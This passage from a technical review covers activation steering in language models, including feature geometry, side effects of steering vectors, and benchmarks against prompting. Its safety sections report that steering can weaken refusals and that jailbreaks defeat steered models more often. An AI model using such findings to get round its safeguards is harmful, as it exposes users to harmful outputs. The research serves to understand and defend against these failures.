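Some concepts may not have a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar latents and examined the activations each group produced together. One group placed the days of the week around a circle. They then asked two larger models which day comes a certain number of days after another. Moving the activation to a different place on the circle changed the answer accordingly, which is stronger evidence that the models use the circle than its shape alone.

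Adding the same vector to every activation works badly when the concepts lie on a circle. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around the circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Thursday gives a point that is still closest to Thursday, but 76% farther from the centre than Thursday is. To move every day forward by one, we have to rotate the activations within the plane of the circle. This intervention is precise, but it requires knowing the whole plane rather than one vector.

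Relations between concepts may also give a single concept several directions. "The dog bites the man" and "the man bites the dog" contain the same concepts, so a plain sum of their directions is the same for both sentences. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) discusses possible solutions. For example, a model could multiply a concept's vector by one matrix when the concept is biting and by another when it is being bitten. The dog then has a different direction in each role, and Wattenberg and Viégas call these extra copies "echo" features. Attention heads can create them because each head multiplies what it copies from an earlier token by its own matrices.

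An autoencoder would probably find a separate latent for each role, and none of them would represent the concept of a dog in general. Steering along one latent would change how the model represents dogs that bite but not dogs that get bitten. Echo features are a theoretical proposal, and it is unknown how common they are in large models. They would make a concept hard to target even if every copy of the concept had its own dimension.

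### Reading coordinates by their signs

In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) argue that researchers don't need to learn directions, because the original coordinates of the residual stream can be read one at a time using only whether each is positive or negative. They call this method Bag of Dims.

Researchers passed every vocabulary token through a model on its own and recorded the sign of each coordinate. For each of 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions or code, they selected 50 example tokens. They kept a coordinate if the proportion of positive values differed by at least 50 percentage points between the examples and the whole vocabulary. A token's score for the concept is the fraction of these coordinates that have the expected sign.

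In four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, these scores were higher for a random token from a concept than for a random token from the rest of the vocabulary at least 99.8% of the time. In running text, the figure was 82 to 96%. The method found none of the concepts in untrained versions of two models and 11 in a third, so the patterns come mostly from training. The signs also hold much of the information the models need for their output. With every number in the final activation vector set to 1 or −1 according to its sign, the models still placed the right next token among their top five 56 to 94% of the time.

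For five concepts per model, the researchers also reversed the signs of the concept's coordinates while the model was running and measured the scores of the concept's tokens. The scores fell in 19 of 20 cases, by an average of about 5 to 22 points depending on the model. Reversing the same number of random coordinates usually had a much smaller effect, but the difference was sometimes small. For countries in Mistral 7B, the drop was 6.2 points for the concept's own coordinates and 3.9 for random ones. The researchers acknowledge that the effect on the scores doesn't establish that the model would write fluent text without the concept.

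These results are consistent with the claim that concepts are spread out. In Gemma 3 4B, the typical concept used 41 of 2,560 coordinates at the standard threshold, and the intervention used a looser threshold that included more. The intervention had an effect only when more than about 200 to 500 coordinates changed sign. Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims*, an earlier version of the work, explains that a single coordinate has no effect because the others outweigh it. Counting matching signs is also a linear readout, the inner product of the activations' signs with a list of 1s, −1s and zeros. *Bag of Dims* therefore replaces a learned direction with a rough one that takes little computation to find.

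We should expect rough directions to work if information is spread over many coordinates. A vector of normally distributed numbers has a cosine similarity of √(2/π), or about 0.80, with the vector of its signs, so replacing the numbers with their signs preserves most of its direction. Nalagatla and colleagues found that sign patterns also work in toy models with superposition, detecting all 41 features that one network stored in 20 dimensions. So they write that their result doesn't refute superposition.

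They argue that large models have little need for superposition, because the signs of different coordinates are nearly independent, sharing less than 0.006 bits of information per pair. But heavy superposition can also produce nearly independent coordinates, so we can infer little from this about how much features overlap. For example, with 10,000 independent random features of equal variance in 1,000 dimensions, the correlation between two coordinates is typically only about 1/√10,000, or 0.01, and their signs share far less than 0.006 bits.

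The number of possible sign patterns is also a poor measure of capacity. Nalagatla and colleagues calculate that D coordinates allow 3^D − 1 patterns, since each coordinate can be required to be positive, required to be negative, or ignored. But a coordinate has only one sign at a time, so if two concepts in the same passage need it to have opposite signs, it can match at most one of them.

The intervention is also much larger than it may sound. Reversing the sign of a coordinate with value x means adding −2x to it. Doing this to 500 average coordinates out of 2,560 adds a vector about 88% as long as the whole activation vector. The researchers had to make the change near the output, because later layers otherwise restored the pattern. In Gemma they made it after the last layer, so no layer processed the changed activations.

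The side effects fit the overlap account. The concepts shared about 35% of their coordinates, and reversing the signs for one concept also damaged others. Leaving out the shared coordinates reduced the damage to another concept to about the level of a random change. This confirms that sharing coordinates caused the damage, and that a targeted change can avoid it if we know which coordinates to leave alone. Making a model mention a concept required changing a different set of coordinates, which hardly overlapped with those that detected it. This worked in 60 to 77% of trials. These results again suggest that a direction that detects a concept well may not be a good one for changing the model's behavior.

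### Overlaps that recur across models

In the small networks studied in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, the interference between unrelated features changed with the random seed. If the same were true of large models, finding an unwanted overlap in one model would not help us predict overlaps in another. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for overlaps that recur in GPT-2-Small and Pythia-70M, two small language models with different training data and designs.

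In one study, researchers used a language model to describe every latent in autoencoders with 32,768 latents each. They found 459,229 pairs of latents whose descriptions had little in common but whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.4 in both models studied. They matched pairs across the models by comparing descriptions. One recurring combination linked places with data types in programming languages.

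The overlaps are much larger than is typical of random directions, which have cosine similarities of about 0.04 in models of this width. But a dictionary of this size contains about 537 million possible pairs, and the researchers searched many layers, so we can't use the count to estimate what share of all overlaps recurs. The matching was also loose, and a poor description could make two related latents look unrelated.

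Gong and colleagues partly checked this by asking two language models whether each pair had a less obvious connection, such as a shared situation or a cause and its effect. At least one model identified a plausible connection in only 27.7% of pairs. They also compared 3,800 of the pairs with others whose descriptions were equally dissimilar but whose directions overlapped much less. A language model judged the strongly overlapping pair to be more closely related 64.3% of the time, against 50% by chance.

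At least some overlaps are therefore not random, and a modest part of the pattern follows relationships that a language model can recognise. The most natural explanation is that the two models learned similar statistics from their texts. Prieto and colleagues found that words that occurred together had overlapping directions in small networks. Splitting and absorption could also produce recurring overlaps, because both dictionaries came from the same kind of training. If the overlaps come from the models rather than the dictionaries, some side effects of pushing a concept should be predictable from one model to another, even when a person would see no connection between that concept and the one affected.

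## Experiments that steer one concept and measure the side effects

Overlap between directions matters for control only if steering a model towards one concept changes its behaviour on others. Researchers test this by steering towards one concept and scoring the model's answers on many others.

### How a steering vector is made

Most steering vectors are differences between average activations. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, used about 50 pairs of prompts for each behaviour. The two prompts in a pair make the same request, but one encourages the behaviour and the other discourages it. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt in a middle layer, subtracted the second from the first, averaged the differences over all pairs and rescaled the result to length 1. They then added this vector v at every token of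 the prompt and the answer:

h′ = h + αnv

Here n is the typical length of an activation vector in that layer, so a steering strength α of 0.1 means adding a vector one tenth that long.

Averaging cancels random differences between the two prompts but keeps consistent ones. If the prompts that encourage thoroughness also encourage long answers, the vector will make answers longer too. Legal text contaminated the French vector in the same way in the earlier example.

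Researchers can get a steering direction d_i from a sparse autoencoder's latent without using pairs of prompts. They can add a multiple of d_i to the activations, or clamp the latent to a fixed value c by adding (c − f_i)d_i, where f_i is the latent's current activation. To suppress a concept, they can remove its direction, a unit vector v, from the activations h with h′ = h − ⟨v, h⟩v. The size of this change depends on how strongly the concept was present.

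Different prompts can produce very different vectors for the same behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for 36 behaviours from seven types of prompt, some of which included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet the vectors worked about equally well on average. About 150 pairs were enough to determine the vector for most behaviours, so a lack of data doesn't explain the differences. Two vectors almost at right angles can steer the same behaviour, and we should expect their side effects to differ.

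### An early test on social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 latents related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, now several generations old, at steering strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 latents, accuracy on general knowledge stayed fairly stable between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The threshold calculation predicts such a usable range, but so does the model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, in which features don't overlap.

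Side effects also appeared within the usable range. One latent responded to discussions of gender bias. Raising it from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. The increase in gender bias could surprise someone who strengthened the latent to make the model less biased. Anthropic had chosen the latents by the texts that activated them, and a latent that responds to a topic doesn't necessarily push the model towards a particular view of it.

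Steering with an anti-abortion latent raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, but it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points. An immigration latent raised the share of anti-immigration answers by only 3.9 points. One reason may be that this latent was much narrower than opposition to immigration. According to Durmus et al. (2024), *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, it responded to the idea of foreigners taking jobs from native workers.

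Strengthening either of two other latents, one for neutrality and one for presenting multiple perspectives, tended to reduce bias in all nine categories of the test. At a strength of 5, the latent for multiple perspectives lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on the same test. Strengthening the neutrality latent slightly reduced accuracy. These latents also changed many things at once, but in this case the researchers wanted a broad effect.

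The study covered 29 latents out of millions and estimated each probability from ten sampled answers to a multiple-choice question. It shows that steering one latent can have large side effects, but not how common such effects are.

### A matrix of side effects

Ong and colleagues measured side effects more systematically. They chose 67 behaviours, such as giving examples, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests, and tried to steer Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B towards each one. They kept only the vectors that reliably moved the target behaviour in the intended direction, which left 52 for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen.

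A model can't show empathy or refuse a request unless the prompt gives it a chance to. The researchers therefore used 96 prompts from six settings, including faulty code, angry customers and requests that might be harmful. For each vector and prompt, they generated four answers at each of five strengths that kept the text fluent, for a total of about 128,000 answers per steered model. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, usually from 1 to 4.

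They then fitted a straight line to each behaviour's scores against steering strength. The average slope over all prompts, multiplied by the width of the vector's strength range, gives one entry in a cross-effect matrix. For example, an entry of 0.25 means that steering behaviour A across its whole range raises the score for behaviour B by 0.25 points on average.

In 33% to 50% of the tested pairs, depending on the model, steering one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on the other. That amounts to about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma-3-4B was more than one point, and it occurred when steering the model to explain its policies clearly also made it volunteer more unrequested suggestions. Some behaviours were much easier to isolate than others. In the same model, steering initiative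 affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected 9.

These effects had a simple structure. A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in each model's matrix. Vectors at one end of this pattern increased initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching and reduced short, punchy answers, while vectors at the other end did the reverse. After adjusting for some behaviours moving more than others, the researchers estimated that the matrix contained the equivalent of about five equally strong patterns, compared with 23 to 26 when the entries were shuffled.

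The scoring method did not create this pattern. When the same judge scored answers from unsteered models, the strongest pattern explained only 8.6 to 10% of the variance. Differences in answer length explained at most 19% of the side effects. About half of the significant effects stayed largely the same after the researchers removed the pattern, so it also leaves much unexplained.

The scores are less certain, so the broad structure is more reliable than any single entry. A second language model from another family agreed closely with the judge on the answers it rescored, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement with the judge met the study's own standard for only four.

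### Predicting side effects from directions

Steering concept A can increase B even when steering B decreases A. This happened in 18 to 26% of the pairs where both effects were significant. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Nearly all of the pairs with opposite effects passed further tests, so they are unlikely to be noise.

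The simplest account of overlap cannot explain why two behaviours would have effects of opposite sign on each other. By the push formula, the effect of A on B is ⟨r_B, v_A⟩ and the effect of B on A is ⟨r_A, v_B⟩. If the model reads each behaviour along its own steering vector, both effects equal ⟨v_A, v_B⟩. Cosine similarity cannot explain opposite signs either, because it gives one number for each pair of vectors. It explained at most 19% of the variance in the side effects on behaviours left out of the fit, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. A vector with low similarity to the refusal direction could still affect refusals.

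The two side effects can still have opposite signs with linear readouts if the steering vectors differ from the readout vectors. Suppose a model reads thoroughness from one coordinate and uncertainty from another, and our estimated steering vectors are (1, 0.5) for thoroughness and (−0.5, 1) for uncertainty. Steering towards thoroughness then raises uncertainty by 0.5, while steering towards uncertainty lowers thoroughness by 0.5. The two vectors are at right angles, so we would predict no side effect from their cosine similarity. Contaminated examples could easily produce such vectors, because thorough answers often mention what is uncertain, while answers that stress uncertainty may cover little else.

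Ong and colleagues used this difference between steering vectors and readouts to forecast side effects without steering the model. They trained a linear probe for each behaviour on ordinary answers, using activations four or five layers after the steering layer. They then fitted a matrix W that predicts these activations from those at the steering layer. The forecast for how steering A affects B is ⟨W v_A, r_B⟩, where r_B is the probe for B.

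For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Cosine similarity got 66 to 75% right on the effects it ranked highest, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. Strong overlap between two vectors therefore gives some information about the direction of a side effect, even though similarity predicts poorly across the whole matrix.

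The identity of the affected behaviour alone explained 34 to 49% of the variance in the size of an effect, compared with 5 to 15% for the identity of the steered behaviour. Some behaviours seem to change whenever someone disturbs the model.

Imperfect probes caused most of the remaining errors. In one test, the researchers fitted the readout vectors to the measured effects of other steering vectors instead of to ordinary text. They then used the inner products of these readouts with the actual change in later activations to predict the side effects of a new vector. The predictions reached a rank correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, compared with 0.33 for ordinary probes in Gemma-3-4B. The push formula thus describes a good part of the side effects, provided we know the model's readout vectors.

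### Side effects on safety

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects that would matter to someone deploying a model. They used five methods to make three small models refuse fewer harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias. They then computed the root mean square of the changes in all the other test scores.

Reasoning performance changed by less than 2 percentage points on average. The largest effects were on social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and on moral and political judgements. These effects averaged more than 10 points in Llama-3.1-8B and about 5 in the other two models. In the worst single result, a social behaviour deteriorated by 76%.

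Some side effects varied between models in ways that would be hard to guess. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers to the left by up to 28% in one model and to the right by up to 25% in another. Side effects also varied between methods with the same aim. In Llama-3.1-8B, two methods both reduced claims unsupported by the model's training data, but one also reduced contradictions of the prompt, while the other increased them. We should expect this if different methods find different vectors for the same behaviour.

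One remedy is to steer only when a prompt resembles those that need it. For refusal, this conditional steering was as effective as steering without safeguards and had much smaller side effects. But conditionally steering Llama-3.1-8B against contradicting its prompt still made the model more biased and led it to comply with more harmful requests. When steering targeted bias, the prompts that needed it were so similar to ordinary ones that the condition often triggered unnecessarily.

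Standard tests can also miss serious side effects. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used steering to try to stop four models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The steered models mostly kept their fluency and general abilities, and they generally still refused harmful requests. But when the researchers put a jailbreak, a text designed to get around a model's safeguards, before the same harmful requests, the steered models were less safe than the unsteered ones in every case, by 5 to 30 percentage points.

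One of the five methods removed the part of the steering vector that overlapped with the direction for refusing truly harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, this limited the loss of safety on plain harmful requests to 3 points, but safety against jailbreaks still fell by 25 points. Goyal and Daumé found that a jailbreak moves a harmful request's activations close to those of harmless requests. A vector that makes the model comply with harmless requests then also acts on the jailbroken request. Orthogonal concept directions would not prevent this, because the model's activations no longer fully separate the two kinds of request.

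### Why steering fails on some inputs

Steering can also have the opposite of its intended effect. In Braun's experiments with Llama 2-7B-Chat, it made the desired answer less likely for about a third of all questions. The figure ranged from 3% for the easiest behaviour to 50% for the hardest.

Braun found that two properties of the training examples predicted larger steering effects and fewer failures for a behaviour. One was how consistently the difference between the two activations in a pair pointed in the same direction across pairs. The other was how well the steering vector separated examples with the behaviour from those without it, measured by the distance between the two groups' averages relative to their spread.

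No type of prompt was consistently better than the others, so Braun concluded that some behaviours do not have a single direction. This would explain why the differences point in different directions, as they would for the days of the week. But a dataset that mixes several behaviours under one name would have the same effect.

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to overlapping concepts instead. They define the ideal change to a prompt's activations as the difference between the activations when the prompt asks for the concept and when it doesn't. This difference forms the axis of a cylinder around the prompt's activations. A steering vector estimated from many other prompts has one part along this axis and another at right angles to it. The second part can help the concept appear or hold it back,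 depending on its direction.

Under the hypothesis, we can't tell in advance which of these will happen. When there are more concepts than dimensions, many combinations of concepts add up to the same vector, as in the example with French, dogs and legal text. So even if we know the ideal push for a prompt, we don't know which concepts that push contains, or which of them the steering vector will strengthen.

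Gao and colleagues tested the idea on 100 concepts in two language models. When they shrank the part of the steering vector perpendicular to the axis, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, but the text stayed coherent for longer. They also found that prompts with similar ideal pushes did not tend to need similar steering strengths. There was almost no correlation (−0.034), which is evidence against the ideal push determining the outcome.

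The first result is good evidence that the off-axis part of the vector matters. The second is weaker support for their explanation, since anything else that varies between prompts could also break the link. The argument about ambiguity also assumes that any number of concepts may be present. Garg and colleagues showed that sparse decoding can often identify the concepts when only a few are present. Gao's null result is compatible with Braun's correlations, because Braun predicted the average success of steering for a whole behaviour, while Gao and colleagues tried to predict its success on individual prompts.

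### Is superposition the cause?

Siu and colleagues consider superposition the simplest explanation for their results but call it only a candidate hypothesis. Confirming it would require identifying the features that overlap with a steering vector and showing that those features produce the side effects, which the researchers did not attempt.

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why features might share dimensions. It calls the overlap incidental interference when unrelated features overlap because the model has too few dimensions to separate them, and structural interference when the model gives related features overlapping directions. Only incidental interference resembles the random overlap in the theoretical example.

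A control experiment by Ong and colleagues is evidence against incidental interference. In the theoretical example, the total disturbance does not depend on the direction of the push, so a random push should disturb unrelated features about as much as a push towards French does. But random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the normal strength, while a typical significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The matrix also has only a small number of patterns, which does not look like random overlap.

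This control covered only six entries of the matrix and one random seed. It may also have been too easy to pass, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random vector lies mostly in directions where they hardly vary. A fairer control would use random combinations of differences between real activations. The study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.1 points or more, so it could have missed many smaller disturbances.

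Links between related concepts explain some of the results better. Durmus et al. repeated part of the Anthropic experiment with prompts instead of steering. The model chose anti-immigration answers 16% of the time when told that it generally supported abortion rights, and 51% of the time when told that it generally opposed abortion. The model evidently links the two opinions without steering, as many people do. But a prompt expressing strong support for abortion rights gave 41%, so the link is not a simple political scale.

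*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) adds that interference depends on how strongly each concept is active, as well as on how much the concepts overlap and how often they occur together. Shi and colleagues mention an example outside language, in which researchers who steered models of brain recordings could not separate two related concepts, a patient's age and signs of disease.

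Relatedness alone cannot account for the dominant pattern that Ong and colleagues found, since the pattern was much weaker in unsteered text. Contaminated vectors may also contribute. How strongly a vector fit the pattern correlated at 0.93 or more with how much it lengthened the answers, so most of the vectors may contain some of the same push towards elaboration, whatever behaviour their prompts were meant to isolate. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* links this kind of contamination to superposition, but contamination only requires two properties to occur together in the examples, so it could happen even if every feature had its own dimension.

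Steering can also push activations outside their training range. Anthropic suggested that its method might produce internal states that are "ungrammatical" for the model. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) saw damage that fits this description when they clamped a single refusal latent in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and tested it on general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

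| Clamp value | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The steered model got more knowledge and mathematics questions wrong, though it did not refuse them, and on MMLU it chose option C far too often. Clamping a latent for Western philosophy did similar or greater damage, and the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Strong steering therefore seems to reduce accuracy in general, rather than through a specific conflict between refusal and mathematics, although widespread crosstalk at high strengths would look much the same.

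This degradation cannot explain most of the side effects in the matrix. Ong and colleagues used only steering strengths that kept the text fluent, and the scores changed roughly in proportion to the strength. If degradation had caused the side effects, they should have been small at low strengths and then grown suddenly.

Layers after the point of steering can turn one change into another. For new steering vectors, including the matrix W raised the rank correlation between forecast and measured effects from 0.25–0.34 to 0.35–0.39 on the behaviours that the probes could detect well. On all 67 behaviours, the improvement was smaller in Gemma-3-4B and disappeared in Gemma-3-12B. A linear map over four or five layers captures only part of what later layers do, so the improvement is a lower bound on their influence.

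How a model was trained may also affect the side effects of steering. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes worked as intended in models that had only been pretrained, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned ones. The suggested reason is that fine-tuning concentrates the activations in fewer directions, which would bring unrelated behaviours closer together. This overlap would not come from a shortage of dimensions.

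The experiments show that steering one behaviour usually changes others, but the evidence that random overlap causes this is weak. The cause affects how much steering could improve. Better examples can remove contamination, and weaker steering can limit the general damage. Side effects from related concepts are harder to avoid, because someone first has to decide whether, for example, a more thorough answer should also admit more uncertainty.

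## Benchmarks of steering against prompting and fine-tuning

Someone who wants a model to talk about baseball can add a steering vector, ask for baseball in the prompt, or fine-tune the model on text about baseball. Most of the experiments on side effects compared steered models only with unsteered ones, so they do not show which method works best.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made the comparison for 500 concepts in two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method had to work a concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model then gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings:

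score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give examples from the same test in *Steering LLMs?*. A model steered towards alcohol correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a warning to drink responsibly. It was rated 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which gives a score of 1.5. A model steered towards China recommended sights in Beijing when asked about Montgomery, Alabama. It was rated 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so its score was 0, although the ordinary average of its ratings is 1.

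The table gives scores averaged over both models and two layers in each. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small correction to the weight matrices instead of changing every weight.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Learned change within a small subspace of the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| One learned direction | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 |
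| Sparse autoencoder latent | 0.165 |

Prompting clearly scored highest, but one of the methods that changed activations did better than LoRA, which changes weights. The difference of means and the learned direction both steer along a single vector at one layer. Training the vector to make the model produce text with the concept more than doubled the score of the difference of means and closed nearly half of its gap to prompting. Overlapping features affect any single vector, so the existence of overlap can't explain the difference between these two methods.

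Prompting gained the most from a larger model. Its score rose from about 0.71 in Gemma-2-2B to 1.07 in Gemma-2-9B, while the scores for the difference of means and for latents hardly changed. Both models had been trained to follow instructions, which favours prompting, and larger models tend to follow instructions better.

AxBench's ratings cover only the target concept and the general quality of the answer. It has no equivalent of Ong et al.'s cross-effect matrix, so a method could shift a model's political views without losing points. Prompts can have such side effects too. In the experiment by Durmus et al., telling a model that it opposed abortion also changed its answers about immigration.

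### Choosing better latents

The concepts in AxBench came from existing labels that a language model had written for latents. If a label is wrong, the latent scores badly even if it steers another concept well. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore labelled latents using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and found the tag that this share predicted best. They kept the 50 best matches among latents that had a noticeable effect on the model's output, and chose a separate steering strength for each.

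In Gemma-2-9B, these latents scored about as well as the LoRA reference from AxBench on several forums, but below prompting. Most of the gap to prompting disappeared on the concept rating alone, so the deficit must come mainly from fluency and instruction following. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research.

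This is good evidence that poor labels worsened the latents' performance in AxBench. But keeping only the best matches limits the test to concepts that the dictionary represents well. Someone who starts with a particular concept may find no latent for it, as with the London boroughs missing from the dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its own dictionary.

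Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, recorded latents' activations while a model wrote its answers and correlated each latent's activation with whether the answer was right. From every layer they took the latent with the highest correlation, without using labels. They then added that latent's direction to the model's activations, scaled by its average activation on correct answers.

Steering raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU from 52.2% to 55.5%, compared with 55.8% for fine-tuning. Of the answers that steering changed, 21% became wrong, compared with 41% for fine-tuning. If all the other changes turned wrong answers into right ones, steering changed about 6% of all answers and fine-tuning about 20%.

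The advantage did not extend to every test. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 30.4% to 35.3%, while steering reached only 30.9%. Both methods made the model worse at school mathematics. Steering did not change accuracy on short factual questions, and many of the latents chosen for multiple-choice tests concerned structured output. Steering may therefore have improved how the model answers multiple-choice questions more than what it knows. It also targeted whatever accompanies correct answers, which is easier than targeting a concept named in advance.

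### Finding better directions

Small decisions about how to extract a vector can determine whether a concept seems steerable. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested 512 concepts, including fears, moods, personas, fields of expertise and places someone might love. They found a vector for the fear of marriage, for example, by comparing prompts with and without an opening instruction to play someone who has this fear.

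Every prompt ended with the same four tokens, which introduce the model's answer, and earlier work had taken the activations from the third. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with these activations succeeded for 99% of the moods but only 10% of the fears. Using the first token instead succeeded for 73% of the moods and 75% of the fears. Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore chose, at each layer, the token that attended most strongly to the added instruction. This raised average success across all five groups from 49.3% to 78.2%.

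The instruction also affects some prompts more than others. A fear of snakes should influence an answer about one's greatest fear more than an answer about the colour of the sky. Davarmanesh and colleagues measured how active the concept was in each prompt by the amount of attention to the instruction, and fitted the vector to these values instead of to yes-or-no labels. This raised success to 94.8%. The improvement was less consistent in larger models. In Llama-3.3-70B, success rose from 74.7% to 83.0%, but in Llama-3.1-70B it fell from 83.0% to 72.5%, and recovering the loss required tripling the number of training prompts.

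The scoring behind these figures is more lenient than AxBench's. For each concept, a judge checked the answers to five questions only for whether they showed the concept. Davarmanesh and colleagues counted the best answer to each question over a range of steering strengths, ten of them in the final experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. If each strength worked 30% of the time, independently, at least one of the ten would work 97% of the time. Results at different strengths are not independent in practice, but 94.8% still overstates how often any one strength would work. The improvement is more reliable because it remained when both kinds of vector had the same range of strengths.

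In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that a useful direction often exists but takes a lot of searching to find. They steered three models, with up to 70 billion parameters, towards 20 concepts such as humour, hedging and the Golden Gate Bridge. An automatic search tried different layers and steering strengths, and a judge scored 100 answers for each combination. The search took an average of 13.7 trials to reach 95% of the best score found.

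To shorten the search, they kept only the 15 layers where the difference vectors from many pairs of prompts agreed most in direction. This cut the average to 8.2 trials, or about 820 answers, and hardly changed the best score, though it noticeably reduced the score in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept. The result also suggests that AxBench underestimated some vectors because it used the same few layers for every concept.

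Some concepts remained difficult to steer. For each one, Robertson and colleagues applied five pairs of contrasting instructions to 100 questions, which gave 500 difference vectors per layer. They divided the average cosine similarity between vectors from the same question by the average over all pairs, and called the ratio granularity. For example, average similarities of 0.6 within a question and 0.3 overall give a granularity of 2. A high value means that different instructions produce similar directions for the same question, but that the direction changes from question to question.

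Concepts with higher granularity tended to have lower best scores (a correlation of −0.46) and to need more trials. On average, the choice of question accounted for 42% of the variation in direction, the wording of the instructions for only 16%, and particular combinations of the two for the rest. Better instructions can therefore remove only part of the variation. A concept whose direction depends on the context would be hard to steer with one vector even if it overlapped with no other concept, as would the days of the week, which lie on a circle.

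Robertson and colleagues also compared steering with the average result of the five instructions used as prompts. Steering came close to prompting or exceeded it for concepts with low granularity, but stayed below it for those with high granularity, even after a long search. Their scoring was more lenient towards steering than AxBench's because it took the ordinary average of a concept rating and a coherence rating, each from 0 to 100. A completely incoherent answer full of the concept would still get 50. Steering can therefore compete with prompting on this measure for low-granularity concepts, but finding a setting that works takes hundreds of test answers.

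If one vector is a poor compromise, a method could use several directions. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, multiplied the activations h by a matrix C instead of adding a vector:

h′ = βCh, where C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

R is the average outer product of the activations recorded while the model performs a task, I is the identity matrix, and β and a are settings. If the recorded activations have an average squared size of λ along one of R's main directions, C multiplies that direction by λ/(λ + a⁻²). With a = 0.1, the best value in most of the paper's experiments, a direction with λ = 900 keeps 90% of its size and one with λ = 1 keeps 1%. The method therefore preserves the directions that are active during the task and shrinks the rest.

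In GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, steering with this matrix instead of an added vector raised accuracy from 32.0% to 81.6% at naming a country's capital, and from 18.9% to 59.0% at translating English words into French. Part of the advantage came from a weak baseline, because the vector reached 63.9% and 34.3% once Postmus and Abreu subtracted a general average activation from it. The matrix shrinks everything outside the task's main directions, so it could also remove information that a longer answer would need. Postmus and Abreu used tasks with very short answers and did not test the model's general abilities, so their results show that the matrix steers more effectively but don't show whether it is also more selective.

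### Steering without losing the prompt

General abilities can suffer badly when steering interferes with attention. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied methods that add a vector λr to the query vectors inside attention heads. The query's match with token j then changes by

λ⟨r, k_j⟩/√d′

where k_j is the token's key vector and d′ is the length of the query. If this amount is the same for every token, the attention weights do not change and the steering has no effect. The steering therefore works only by moving attention from some tokens to others, and it can move attention away from tokens that the model needs. In one example, a model steered towards power-seeking was given a mathematics problem and answered that the price of a pizza was missing, although the problem stated it.

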